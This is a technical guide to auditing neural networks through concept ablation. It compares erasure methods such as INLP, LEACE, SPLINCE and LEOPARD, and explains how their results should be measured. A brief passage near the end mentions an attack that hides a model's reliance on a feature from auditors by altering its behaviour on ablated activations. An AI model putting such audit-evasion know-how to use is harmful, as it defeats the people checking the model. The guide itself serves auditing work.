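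### Converting from standardized features

If the auditor standardized the activations before fitting, the probe sees z = (h − m) ⊘ σ, where m and σ hold each dimension's mean and standard deviation and ⊘ means division dimension by dimension. Since

w_z·z = (w_z ⊘ σ)·h − constant,

the same probe in the model's own units has the weights w_h = w_z ⊘ σ. Ablating along w_z itself would remove a different direction from the one the probe uses.

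If the auditor computed a difference of means from standardized activations, they need to multiply each entry by σ, rather than divide by it as with probe weights, because one standard deviation equals σ in the original units. Computing the difference from the original activations is simpler.

Dividing the probe's weights by σ can produce a direction along which the activations barely vary. Suppose a probe gives a weight of 1 to each of two standardized dimensions whose original standard deviations are 0.01 and 10. The converted weights are 100 and 0.1, so after scaling to length one, the direction points almost entirely along the first dimension. If the two dimensions are independent, the activations vary along this direction with a standard deviation of about 0.014. Ablating it removes almost none of the variation in the layer, so an unchanged output is weak evidence that the model doesn't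 rely on the concept.

Jiang checks for this by comparing the variance of the activations along the probe's direction with their variance along random directions. In most of the sequence models tested, the probe's direction had tens of times more variance. The exception was a pretrained Mamba model, fine-tuned to track whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. Its ratio averaged 1.0, and ablating the direction lowered accuracy by 0.02%. Jiang doesn't interpret single-direction ablations when the ratio is below three. This threshold is a rule of thumb, but the check takes little time and works equally well for image models.

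### Concepts with more than two values

A concept such as weather may have four categories: clear, rain, snow and fog. A probe for K categories has K weight vectors, but adding the same vector to all of them doesn't change its predictions. The predictions depend only on the differences between the weight vectors, which span at most K − 1 dimensions. For the class means, too, only the differences matter, so the auditor can subtract the average of the K means from each of them. The resulting vectors span a *concept subspace* of up to K − 1 dimensions, or three for weather. A single direction, such as the mean for snow minus the mean for clear weather, is enough only for a question about those two categories.

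If some categories have almost the same mean, a singular value decomposition can reduce the subspace further. It finds perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much the category means differ along each. But small differences between means can still carry information, so an auditor who drops the lower-ranked directions tests for only part of the concept.

The pattern formula also works for a continuous concept such as age. If y is the patient's age, v = cov(h, y)/var(y) is the average change in the activation per year of age. An unpenalized regression probe instead has weights S⁻¹cov(h, y), where S is the covariance matrix of all the activations, so its weights cancel distractors just as a classifier's do.

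One vector captures only a straight-line relationship. If an activation dimension is high for children and old people but low for everyone in between, its covariance with age may be zero. The auditor can add a second vector for the square of age, or divide patients into age groups and use the group means. Time of day is cyclical, so it needs at least two vectors, one for the sine and one for the cosine of the hour's angle on a 24-hour clock.

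### How much the direction varies

A concept direction is an estimate, and a new sample of images gives a somewhat different one. For the difference of means, Schnoor and colleagues give the covariance of this estimate as

Σ₊/n₊ + Σ₋/n₋,

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positives and negatives and Σ₊ and Σ₋ are the covariances of their activations.

Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, kept the positives fixed and varied the number of random negatives, N, from 10 to 300. The variance of the CAV fell roughly in proportion to 1/N for logistic regression, SVMs and the difference of means, and for image models including ResNet-50, a vision transformer and CLIP. On tabular data, the difference of means varied least for a given computing time. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend using it with as many negatives as possible when the direction itself needs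 to be stable, as it does for ablation.

More negatives help only up to a point, because they shrink only one of the two terms in the covariance. With 50 positives and the same covariance in both classes, going from 50 to 500 negatives lowers the total variance by 45%, and no number of negatives could lower it by more than half. Extra negatives also do not correct a poor choice of negatives, because the direction converges to the difference between the positives and whatever the auditor compared them with.

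TCAV scores can stay unstable even when the CAV is stable. The score is the share of a class's images for which a step along the CAV raises the class score. For some images, the change in class score is so close to zero that a tiny rotation of the CAV flips its sign. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging TCAV scores over several runs, each with its own modest set of negative examples.

The random seed can also affect the concept direction. TCAV's standard implementation fits its SVM with stochastic gradient descent, which processes the examples in random order, so runs that stop early may end with different weights for different seeds. Penalised logistic regression has a single best solution, and the difference of means needs no optimisation, so for these two methods the seed matters only if it determines which images the auditor uses.

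Retraining the network with a new seed changes what its dimensions represent, so directions from the two networks are not comparable. The auditor has to estimate a new direction in the retrained network and compare the effects of ablating each direction in its own network. *Beyond Single Concept Vector* (2025), a study of language models, gives the variation between estimates as a reason to represent a concept with a subspace rather than a single vector.

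### Comparing two estimates

If two directions u and v have cosine similarity c, ablating along u leaves a fraction √(1 − c²) of v's length. So even when two estimates of a concept direction are similar, ablating along one leaves part of the other, 44% of its length at c = 0.9 and 14% at c = 0.99.

To measure sampling error, an auditor can split the images into two halves that share no patients or drives, and compute a difference of means from each. If the two resulting directions have a cosine of r with each other, each has a cosine of about √r with the direction that unlimited data of the same kind would give. The direction computed from all the images has a cosine of about √(2r/(1 + r)) with that same direction. For example, if r is 0.5, this suggests a cosine of about 0.71 for each half and 0.82 for the full set. Each half must have its own negatives, because shared negatives put the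 same errors in both estimates and raise r.

A high cosine between the two directions shows that the estimate is repeatable. The estimate may still be wrong, because a confound present in both halves shifts both directions the same way.

A low cosine between two sets of classifier weights is harder to interpret. In an example from Jiang, a layer stores the same value y in two dimensions, so h = (y, y). The weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) both recover y exactly, although their cosine is zero. The difference of means points along (1, 1), so it includes both copies.

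It also helps to compute the cosine between the classifier's weights and the difference of means from the same images. This cosine is 0.71 in the two-dimensional example with c and d, where ablating along the weights leaves 71% of the distance between the class means. If the cosine is low in a real layer and both estimates are stable across halves of the data, the classifier is probably cancelling strong distractors, and ablating along its weights will leave much of the concept in place.

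## Removing the concept from the activations

Methods of ablation differ in how many directions they delete and in how much else they damage.

### Subtracting one direction

Let ŵ be the concept direction scaled to length one, whether it comes from a probe's weights or from a difference of means. The shortest step that changes the component of h along ŵ is a step along ŵ itself, so h′ = h − aŵ for some number a. The new component is h′·ŵ = h·ŵ − a, because ŵ·ŵ = 1. Setting it to zero gives a = h·ŵ and therefore

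h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ.

Suppose h = (3, 1) and ŵ = (0.6, 0.8). Then h·ŵ = 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6, and subtracting 2.6ŵ = (1.56, 2.08) gives h′ = (1.44, −1.08). The component of h′ along ŵ is 0.864 − 0.864 = 0.

The second coordinate of h′ is now −1.08. Many networks apply a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and no image can produce this value in the output of a ReLU. Even in layers that allow negative numbers, a component of zero along ŵ can be abnormal. If every real image has a component between 2 and 3.5, the later layers never received a zero there during training. The output may then change because the activation is abnormal, and the auditor could mistake this for reliance on the concept.

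The usual remedy is to set the component to its average instead of zero:

h′ = h − ((h − μ)·ŵ)ŵ,

where μ is the mean activation. If μ = (2, 2), every image ends up with a component of 2.8, and h = (3, 1) moves to (3.12, 1.16). That is a step of length 0.2 instead of 2.6. The activation can still end up as a combination of values that no image produces, but it usually stays much closer to the normal range.

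The two formulas differ only by the vector (μ·ŵ)ŵ, which is the same for every image. A new linear classifier trained on the ablated activations can cancel this vector by adjusting its intercept, but the layers of a frozen model can't adjust, so keeping the mean matters most when the auditor leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The choice of μ also matters in that case. If 90% of the images show lane markings, the overall mean lies close to the activations for those images, so ablation moves the activations for images without markings much further. Using the midpoint between the two class means avoids this imbalance.

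For a concept with several directions, the auditor subtracts the component along each one:

h′ = h − Σⱼ((h − μ)·vⱼ)vⱼ.

The vectors vⱼ must have length one and be perpendicular to each other. Otherwise, subtracting the component along one of them partly restores the component along another.

### Iterative nullspace projection

After one projection, a new probe can often find the concept along a different direction. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, therefore repeat the projection until linear probes fail. They call the method iterative nullspace projection (INLP), because the nullspace of a classifier is the set of activations for which its weights give a score of zero. It works as follows:

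1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the activations.
2. Project all activations onto the classifier's nullspace. For a concept that is either present or absent, this means subtracting the component along the classifier's weights.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected activations and project them again.
4. Stop when a new classifier does no better than guessing the most common label, or after a fixed number of rounds.

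Each new classifier's weights are perpendicular to those of all the earlier classifiers, so the rounds combine into one projection that, for a binary concept, deletes one dimension per round. Ravfogel and colleagues compute this projection from the full set of weights instead of multiplying the individual projections, which would accumulate rounding errors. The auditor should apply the stopping rule to images that the classifier was not trained on, because in a layer with many dimensions the classifier can separate its training images round after round without learning anything about the concept.

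Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on word vectors, which represent words as lists of numbers. Before INLP, a linear classifier distinguished words associated with men from words associated with women with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds, its accuracy fell to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. INLP also removes a concept only from the dataset as a whole, so a linear classifier that can't predict gender across a collection of biographies might still predict it among the nurses. In their experiments on classifying biographies, the researchers therefore trained each round's classifier on one randomly chosen profession.

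INLP can delete much more than the concept. In the two-dimensional example with lane markings c and brightness d, ablating along the probe's weights left (c/2 + d)(1, 1), which still contains c. A second round removes the (1, 1) direction too, which deletes the rest of both the markings and the brightness. Ablating once along the difference of means keeps some of the brightness.

Experiments on word vectors are consistent with this example. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that one projection along the difference of means hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, while disturbing the similarities between other words less. *Shielded Representations* (2023) also points out that each projection shortens the activations, so enough rounds shrink them to zero.

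### INLP and two alternatives on image activations

Anand compared INLP with two other methods in *Testing Concept Ablation Algorithms*, an informal write-up of experiments on a CLIP vision transformer using Lovering and Pavlick's synthetic images. Anand froze the encoder and trained classifiers on its output until they recognised the 18 classes with more than 95% accuracy.

INLP made the probe for the targeted concept less accurate, but the 18-way classifiers still performed well. Some values, such as "oval", were harder to remove than others. Anand deleted only one direction because deleting more than one damaged all the concepts.

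The second method, relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure (RLACE), alternates between training a classifier to detect the concept in the projected activations and adjusting the projection to maximize that classifier's loss. RLACE lowered the accuracy of both the probes and the 18-way classifiers, as ablation should if the classifiers use the concept. However, the results depended heavily on the settings. Deleting 15 or more directions hurt performance, and the default 75,000 training steps often worked worse than 10,000.

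The third method changes each activation by gradient descent until a probe predicts a chosen value, such as "rectangle" instead of "oval". It changed the targeted concept effectively and left the others largely intact, especially with deeper probes and later layers. But it replaces one value with another, so it tests how the model responds to a different shape rather than how it performs without shape information.

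Layout and shape have three values each and so usually span two dimensions, so deleting one direction would normally leave some of the concept behind. This is a simpler explanation for at least part of the INLP results than Anand's conclusion that the network stores each concept in several redundant forms. RLACE did better when allowed to delete more. These experiments therefore show only that deleting a single direction was not enough here, not that linear erasure fails on image encoders.

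### LEACE: the exact condition for linear erasure

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that a method stops every linear classifier from predicting a concept better than a constant guess if and only if it makes the mean activation the same for every value of the concept. "Better" here means a lower loss, for any loss function that is convex in the classifier's score, such as logistic loss, the standard choice for probes.

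If the mean activation is the same for every value of the concept, no linear classifier can predict the concept better than the best constant guess. A linear classifier's average score for the images with one value equals its score for their mean activation, so equal means give the same average score for every value. Because the loss is convex, the classifier's average loss for each value is at least as high as the loss at that average score. A constant guess with that score therefore does at least as well as the classifier.

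Equal means are also necessary. Start with a logistic probe that has weights of zero and always outputs π, the share of positives. The gradient of its loss with respect to the weights is

π(1 − π)(μ₋ − μ₊).

If the two means differ, this gradient is not zero, and moving the weights slightly in the direction μ₊ − μ₋ lowers the loss. The constant guess is therefore not the best linear classifier.

#### The formula

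Many transformations make the means equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the activations least on average:

h′ = h − W⁺PW(h − μ).

The factors act from right to left:

- **h − μ** centres the activation, so that the average over all images stays where it was.
- **W** is the whitening matrix Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance matrix of all the activations. It rescales and mixes the dimensions until they are uncorrelated and activations vary equally in every direction.
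- **P** keeps only the part of the whitened activation that lies in the directions correlated with the concept. These are the columns of W·cov(h, z), where z holds the concept labels.
- **W⁺** reverses the whitening and returns this part to the layer's original units. If Σ has no inverse, W and W⁺ use a pseudoinverse, which ignores directions in which the activations do not vary.

Subtracting the result from h removes the concept's linear signal. For a concept with K values, LEACE deletes at most K − 1 dimensions.

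With only two values, the formula simplifies to

h′ = h − [w·(h − μ)/(w·δ)]δ,

where δ = μ₊ − μ₋ is the difference of means and w = Σ⁻¹δ gives the weights of a least-squares probe, up to scale. LEACE thus uses the probe's weights to measure how much of the concept an activation contains, and the difference of means as the direction in which to subtract it.

In the example with lane markings and brightness, w is proportional to (1, −1) and δ is (2, 0). The measured amount is c, and subtracting c(1, 0) from (c + d, d) gives h′ = (d, d). This removes the markings and keeps the brightness in both coordinates, whereas ordinary projection along (1, 0) left only (0, d). If a frozen model adds the two coordinates, LEACE changes its output from c + 2d to 2d, removing only the markings' contribution.

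This result is consistent with the fact that an orthogonal projection moves each point to the nearest point on a given line or plane, because LEACE can choose the line or plane. Equal means determine only which direction the method has to delete, so LEACE chooses where the activations end up to keep the average change as small as possible. Its projection is *oblique*, meaning that it moves points at an angle other than 90 degrees to the chosen line or plane.

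#### LEACE compared with INLP

Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment from *Amnesic Probing* that tested part of speech. They erased the 18 part-of-speech categories from one layer of BERT at a time and measured how well the model still predicted words. Twenty rounds of INLP deleted 360 of the 768 dimensions, and classifiers could still detect part of speech, whereas LEACE deleted 17 dimensions.

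The choice of method changed the conclusion about where BERT uses part of speech. Removing part of speech with INLP had the largest effect in layer 6, while removing it with LEACE had only a mild effect up to layer 8 and the largest effect in layer 11. Since INLP removed nearly half of each layer's dimensions, its effect in layer 6 may have little to do with part of speech.

In another test, LEACE erased gender from BERT's activations for short biographies. Linear classifiers then predicted gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. LEACE was also about a hundred times faster than RLACE, because it computes its answer directly, without any training.

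#### What the theorem does not cover

The guarantee applies to the images used to compute μ, Σ and the concept's covariance. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), which applies LEACE to image activations, notes that the means may still differ on new images. Estimating Σ takes many images, since a layer with 768 dimensions has 295,296 distinct variances and covariances. With too few images, the weights w fit noise, and LEACE subtracts a noisy amount from each new activation.

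He and colleagues also point out that a linear score can still be informative, as measured by AUROC, when the two classes have equal means. The same is true of accuracy. Suppose an activation has one dimension. It is −1 in 90% of positive images and 9 in the rest, and it is 1 in 90% of negative images and −9 in the rest. Both means are zero, so a logistic probe fitted to these data gives a constant output. Yet the rule "negative numbers mean the concept is present" is right 90% of the time. Real activations are rarely so lopsided, but a later layer could apply such a rule.

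The theorem also covers continuous concepts such as age, if the auditor measures readability with least-squares regression. The formula is the same, with each patient's age in place of the label. Applying it removes only the linear relationship between the activations and age.

### Keeping information about the task

Erasing a concept can also erase information that the task needs. If most people with glasses in a dataset are smiling, the mean difference for smiling resembles the one for glasses, and deleting one removes part of the other. To prevent this, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) add a second condition to LEACE in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*. Their method is called SPLINCE (SPLICE in an early version of the paper).

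SPLINCE looks for the matrix M that changes the activations least while satisfying two conditions:

M·cov(h, z) = 0 and M·cov(h, y) = cov(h, y),

where z is the concept and y is the task label. The left-hand condition erases the concept, as in LEACE. The right-hand condition preserves the linear relationship between the activations and the task. The solution is

M = W⁺V(UᵀV)⁻¹UᵀW.

W again whitens the activations. The columns of U span all whitened directions perpendicular to the concept, so Uᵀ removes the concept's component. The columns of V span the space where the activations must end up, which includes the task's directions. The factor (UᵀV)⁻¹ keeps anything already in that space unchanged. No solution exists if the concept and the task share exactly the same direction.

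#### When the choice of projection matters

Holsteg and colleagues also proved that the choice between such methods often makes no difference after retraining. Two projections that delete the same directions lead to the same predictions if the auditor then trains a new linear classifier without a penalty on large weights. The new classifier, unlike an existing one, can compensate for any difference in where the activations ended up.

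They erased gender from the last layer of a BERT model trained to recognise 28 professions from biographies. The results below are averages over three runs.

| Method | Accuracy with existing classifier, % | Accuracy with retrained classifier, % |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 81.31 | 81.55 |
| Orthogonal projection along the difference of means | 78.35 | 81.47 |
| LEACE | 81.07 | 81.62 |
| SPLINCE | 81.11 | 81.64 |

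Before the classifier was retrained, orthogonal projection lowered its accuracy by three points and LEACE lowered it by a quarter of a point. An auditor using orthogonal projection might conclude that the classifier relies on gender for three points of accuracy, when most of the loss comes from the method. After retraining, the differences between methods disappeared.

SPLINCE and LEACE performed almost equally here, but gender was only moderately related to the 28 professions. In a version of the data where gender matched the label "professor" in 90% of cases, LEACE kept 7% of the squared length of the activations' covariance with the label, orthogonal projection kept 0.1%, and SPLINCE kept all of it by design.

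#### A test on photographs

In the paper's only image experiment, Holsteg and colleagues took 10,000 CelebA portraits, chosen so that smiling and wearing glasses coincided in 90% of cases, and reduced them to 50 by 50 grey pixels. They then used SPLINCE to erase smiling from the pixels while keeping the pixels' relationship with glasses. This darkened the area around the eyes in people with glasses and lightened it in people without them. The experiment used no neural network, so it gives no evidence about how SPLINCE affects an image model's output.

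The pictures show a problem with using SPLINCE in audits. SPLINCE preserves the activations' relationship with the task by strengthening the remaining evidence for the task. Suppose a classifier detects glasses partly by using smiles as evidence. After SPLINCE, the part of the activation that carried the smile may carry extra evidence of glasses, and the classifier may do just as well as before. The auditor would then miss its reliance on smiles.

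Such strengthening has occurred in a language model. Holsteg and colleagues erased gender stereotypes from Llama 2 7B and measured how strongly factual gender, as in "waitress", affected the odds that the model chose "he" over "she". The effect rose from 15.71 to 24.27 with SPLINCE and fell to 12.14 with LEACE. They recommend SPLINCE for studying frozen models because it does less damage to related information. That makes it useful for repairing a model, but LEACE is safer for detecting reliance. If accuracy drops with LEACE but not with SPLINCE, the drop may reflect lost task information.

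### Nonlinear erasure

Linear erasure can leave a lot of information that a nonlinear classifier can recover, such as the patient's sex in the chest X-ray activations that Kim, Kim and colleagues altered. The layers after the ablation are also nonlinear, so they may be able to recover it.

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, try to match the entire distribution of activations across the values of the concept, and not just the means. Their method, LEOPARD, learns an orthogonal projection onto r dimensions, where the user chooses r. It measures the remaining difference between two groups with the maximum mean discrepancy:

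MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)].

Here x and x′ are projected activations from one group, y and y′ are from the other, and E denotes an average over pairs. The function k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²) is close to 1 when x and y are near each other and close to 0 when they are far apart. If the groups have the same distribution, activations are as similar across groups as within them, and the discrepancy is zero. For this k, it is zero only when the distributions match. LEOPARD works better when LEACE removes the linear signal first.

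The researchers tested LEOPARD on BERT's activations for biographies, with gender as the concept. Before erasure, a neural network recognised gender with 99.4% accuracy and profession with 80.0%. Keeping only 150 of the 768 dimensions reduced these figures to 55.9% for gender, close to the 53.5% from always guessing the more common gender, and 65.5% for profession. Deleting 618 dimensions raises the same problem for an audit as many rounds of INLP, because any drop in the model's performance could come from the loss of other information. LEOPARD also works only for concepts with separate categories, so it would need age groups instead of exact ages.

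Other methods replace the projection with a trained network. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, train a series of small networks, each of which makes the activations less dependent on the concept. Nonlinear classifiers then predicted the concept at close to chance, whereas the best earlier methods left them 8 to 14 points above it. However, the audited model's later layers cannot use the new features. The method can therefore test how well a new classifier performs without the concept, but not how the existing model would.

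Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) offer a way around this in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*. They train an encoder to produce a summary of the activation without the concept, and a decoder to rebuild the activation from that summary and the concept's value. Changing the value given to the decoder produces an activation in the original format, such as one for the same biography with a different gender. An auditor could feed this activation to the frozen model. They proved that erasure is complete if the reconstruction is perfect and the summary is independent of the concept, but training does not guarantee either condition. The proof also assumes that the concept is independent of everything else in the activation, which is rarely true of properties such as age.

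All three groups tested their methods on text, so how well the methods work on image activations is unknown. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a network could store the concept in something like encrypted form.

### Where to intervene

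An ablation tests reliance on a concept only if it removes the concept from every path to the output. The activations to change depend on the architecture.

#### Convolutional networks

In a convolutional network, the auditor can apply the same ablation at every position p of the grid:

hₚ′ = hₚ − ((hₚ − μ)·ŵ)ŵ.

Many networks end by averaging the grid and applying a linear classifier. In that last grid, ablating every position gives the same result as ablating the average, because ablation and averaging are both linear. In earlier layers the two are not interchangeable, because later convolutions combine neighbouring positions before the averaging.

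Ablating a direction found in the flattened grid removes a spatial pattern, so information about lane markings may remain in the activations when the car changes lanes and the markings appear in an unusual place.

An eraser fitted to activations averaged over all positions can also leave information behind, because it makes the class means of the average equal but not necessarily the class means at each position. For example, markings could raise a value in the lower half of the grid and lower it in the upper half. These differences cancel in the average, but a later layer that treats the two halves differently can still use them. Fitting a separate eraser for each position or region avoids this but requires more images.

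#### Vision transformers

In a vision transformer, information moves between tokens through attention. A simplified formula for how one attention step updates the class token t is

t_new = t + Σₚ aₚBhₚ,

where hₚ is the token of patch p, aₚ is the weight the step gives to that patch, and B is a learned matrix. If the auditor ablates only t, the sum still contains whatever the patches hold about the concept, and the next attention step can write it back into the class token. Ablating only the patch tokens leaves the concept in the class token instead.

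How much information a class token contains depends on the layer. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) reports that in the CLIP model ViT-L/14, probes for image classes did worse on the class token than on ordinary patch tokens in the middle layers, and better in the final layers. Ablating only the class token halfway through such a network may therefore have little effect even if the model relies on the concept. Ablating only that token is enough only after the last attention step, and only if the classifier uses no other token.

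Removing the concept only from the patches that show lane markings is also risky, because other tokens have already absorbed some of their content. Even a patch that one layer ignores can affect later layers. *Certified, Not Explained* (2026) describes this in a vision state space model, which processes patches in sequence. One block masked certain patches in only part of its computation, so their content still travelled along the residual path, and a later block that used those positions could recover it.

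The most reliable option is to ablate all tokens, including the class token, at the same point in the residual stream between two layers. Later layers then receive only ablated activations, but they can still use nonlinear traces of the concept. Suppose a value is always 0 without the concept, and either 1 or −1, equally often, with it. Its mean is zero in both cases, so linear erasure does not change it, but a later layer can compute its absolute value, from which a linear probe can detect the concept perfectly. *Inference Dynamics* (2026), a study of image classifiers, likewise warns that removing a cue linearly at one fixed point does not prove that the model's decision no longer depends on it.

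#### One layer or several

If a concept reappears after being removed from one layer, ablating several layers can remove it again. Each eraser has to be fitted to activations that the earlier erasers have already altered, not to those of the original model, because an ablation in one layer changes the activations in the next. Belrose and colleagues call their procedure for this *concept scrubbing*. They fit LEACE to the first layer, apply it, pass the altered activations to the second layer, fit a new eraser there, and continue to the last layer.

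"LEACE: Perfect linear concept erasure in closed form" used LEACE to erase part of speech from every layer of several language models, and measured their prediction error in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, LEACE raised the error from 0.69 to 1.73. Deleting equally large random subspaces left it at 0.69, so deleting that many dimensions does not by itself explain the increase. Orthogonal projection, without whitening or keeping the mean, raised the error to 3.24, which is worse than the 2.90 obtained by predicting tokens from their frequency alone. That result would have greatly exaggerated the model's reliance on part of speech.

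Some methods can harm the model's performance when applied at several layers. When Holsteg and colleagues applied SPLINCE to more layers of Llama 2 7B, the model became less accurate at working out which profession a pronoun referred to. Scrubbing is also a broader test than ablating one layer, because it tests whether the model can manage without linear access to the concept at any depth. Ablating one layer tests whether later layers use what that layer contains.

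It also matters whether the auditor ablates before or after normalization. Transformers usually rescale each token to a standard size before passing it to the next module. If the auditor removes a large component from a token before this step, the rescaling enlarges the rest. Belrose and colleagues therefore apply the eraser immediately after normalization. In a vision transformer with the same design, the auditor would need to do this at the input of every later module, because the residual stream still carries the concept.

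## Measuring the effect on the model's output

An auditor can measure the effect of ablating a concept in two ways. The *frozen readout* passes the altered activations through the rest of the model without changing its weights. It tests whether the model uses the removed information. The *retrained readout* trains a new classifier for the task on the altered activations. It tests whether the task can be done equally well without that information.

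### When the two readouts disagree

Suppose a driving model's activation has two coordinates that both give the car's distance from the edge of the lane. The model computes the first from the lane markings and the second from the kerb, but its last layer uses only the first to steer. If the auditor ablates the first coordinate, the frozen model gives the same steering command for every image. A new last layer trained on the ablated activations learns to use the second coordinate and steers as well as before. The frozen model's failure shows that it relies on the markings, even though retraining shows that the task doesn't require them on roads with a kerb.

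Ablating a concept can leave a frozen model's output unchanged even if a retrained last layer would use the concept. Suppose a model that controls a car's speed has one coordinate for the distance to the car ahead and another for how wet the road is, and its last layer ignores the wetness. Ablating the wetness doesn't change the frozen model's output. But a new last layer trained on the original activations would use both coordinates and do better than one trained on the ablated activations.

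A classifier retrained on ablated activations must be compared with a new classifier trained on the unaltered activations, using the same images and settings. Comparing it with the model's original classifier would mix the effects of ablation and retraining.

The frozen readout is the right measure for auditing a finished model that is already steering cars or reading X-rays. The retrained readout suits a general-purpose encoder on which hospitals will train their own classifiers. It is also less sensitive to damage from the ablation method, as the BERT experiment on professions showed.

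The more of the model an auditor retrains, the less the result reveals about the original. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) gives an extreme example. It compares ways of testing whether an explanation made up of concept directions and a weight for each reproduces the model's output. One existing test, from a method called ConceptSHAP, trains a small network to rebuild the activation from the concept scores, then passes the rebuilt activation to the model's last layer.

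Kumar and Ahuja ran this test on a ResNet-50 that recognises 101 kinds of object. With random directions, the rebuilt activations gave the same top class as the model for 97.6% of images. With directions taken from the model's own last layer, which explain its output perfectly, the figure was 9.0%. The random directions apparently preserved enough information for the new network, which has about a million weights, to recover the class. When they trained the new network with a different loss, agreement was about 6% for both sets of directions, so the score depended heavily on how the network was trained.

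### The change in a linear output

If the rest of the model is a single linear layer, a short formula gives the frozen readout. Let the output be v·h, where v holds the layer's weights, and let ŵ be the concept direction scaled to length one. Setting the component along ŵ to zero gives h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ, so the new output is

v·h′ = v·h − (h·ŵ)(ŵ·v).

Ablating the concept direction changes the output by −(h·ŵ)(ŵ·v). The factor h·ŵ measures how much of the concept direction the activation contains, and ŵ·v measures how strongly the output responds to that direction. If either factor is zero, the output stays the same.

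If h = (3, 1), ŵ = (0.6, 0.8) and v = (1, 0), then h·ŵ = 2.6 and ŵ·v = 0.6. Ablating ŵ therefore changes the output by −2.6 × 0.6 = −1.56, from 3 to 1.44.

If the auditor sets the component to its average instead of zero, the output changes by −((h − μ)·ŵ)(ŵ·v). With μ = (2, 2), the average component is 2.8. The image's component is slightly lower, at 2.6, so ablation now raises the output from 3 to 3.12. The choice of reference value therefore affects the size and even the sign of the effect on a single image, but it doesn't change the difference between the effects on two images.

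For a linear output, these changes average exactly zero over the images used to compute μ, however strongly the model relies on the concept. An auditor who reports only this average would therefore always find no effect. Averaging the absolute values of the changes avoids this problem.

The formula also shows how a correlation between the concept and the task can look like reliance. If ŵ comes from the difference of means δ, then ŵ·v = (v·δ)/‖δ‖, and v·δ is the difference in average output between images with the concept and images without it. LEACE also subtracts a multiple of δ. At a linear last layer, both methods therefore change the output if and only if the average output differs between the two groups. For example, if a disease is more common in old age, an accurate model will give older patients higher scores on average, so ablating age will change the scores even if the model responds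 only to signs of the disease. Auditors can reduce this effect by choosing images in which the disease is equally common and equally severe in both age groups.

### TCAV on the same numbers

TCAV measures how the output responds to a small step along the concept direction. If f(h) is the score that the rest of the model gives to a class, the sensitivity for one image is

S(h) = ∇f(h)·ŵ,

where ∇f(h) is the gradient of the score with respect to the activation. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S(h) is positive.

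For the linear output, the gradient is v for every image, so S is always 0.6 and the TCAV score is 1. The table compares this with ablation to zero for three activations.

| Activation h | Component h·ŵ | Sensitivity S | Output before ablation | Output after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 2.6 | 0.6 | 3 | 1.44 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 0.6 | 4 | 4 |
| (1, −2) | −1 | 0.6 | 1 | 1.6 |

TCAV treats all three images alike, but ablation lowers the model's output for one, leaves it unchanged for another and raises it for the third. The effect of ablation depends on how much of the concept direction each image's activation contains.

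The TCAV score also doesn't depend on the size of the sensitivity. With v = (1, −0.74), S falls to 0.008 and ablation changes the output for h = (3, 1) by only 0.02, but the TCAV score is still 1. In a linear last layer, almost any direction gives a score of 0 or 1, and about half of all random directions give 1. TCAV therefore includes a test of its scores against those of random vectors, as Nicolson and colleagues describe.

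In a nonlinear model, a tiny step along ŵ may affect the output differently from ablation. Suppose the output is the first coordinate of h, capped at 2. For h = (3, 1), the output is 2, and a tiny step along ŵ doesn't change it, so S is zero. Ablation lowers both the first coordinate and the output to 1.44.

### Objections to deletion

Kumar and Ahuja argue that deleting concepts is an unreliable way to judge an explanation. No standard reference value is sure to remove a concept completely without affecting others. Deletion can also produce abnormal activations, on which a nonlinear model may behave unpredictably. Kumar and Ahuja cite an attack in which researchers changed a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs to hide its dependence on an undesirable feature. A developer who knew how an auditor would ablate a concept could perhaps hide the model's dependence on it by changing the model's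 behaviour on the ablated activations.

They propose a test called SURF, which deletes nothing. It predicts the output for class i as a weighted sum of concept scores,

ŷᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖPₖ(h),

where Pₖ(h) is the score for concept k and αᵢₖ is the importance that the explanation gives it for that class. SURF then compares these predictions with the model's real outputs for all classes. Kumar and Ahuja applied it to seven methods that find concepts automatically, with five concepts per output. None reproduced the outputs closely. The best result for object recognition still assigned 19.5% of the probability to the wrong classes, relative to the model's own output. For a vision transformer that estimates age from faces, the best explanation missed the model's estimate by an average of 3.67 years.

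SURF tests whether a set of concepts accounts for the output, not whether the output depends on a concept that an auditor has chosen in advance, so it can't replace ablation. It also works only at the last layer. The objection about unpredictable behaviour is weakest there, because a linear layer follows the formula −(h·ŵ)(ŵ·v) for every possible activation, but it matters much more in earlier layers. The objection about reference values applies at every layer, as the outputs of 1.44 and 3.12 for the same image illustrate.

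### Choosing what to measure

Accuracy is easy to interpret, but it can stay the same while many decisions change. If a model gets 900 of 1,000 images right, and ablation corrects 50 mistakes while causing 50 new ones, accuracy stays at 90% although 100 decisions have changed. Counting changed decisions shows this and doesn't require labeled images. It doesn't show whether the changes were improvements, so it is best to use both measures.

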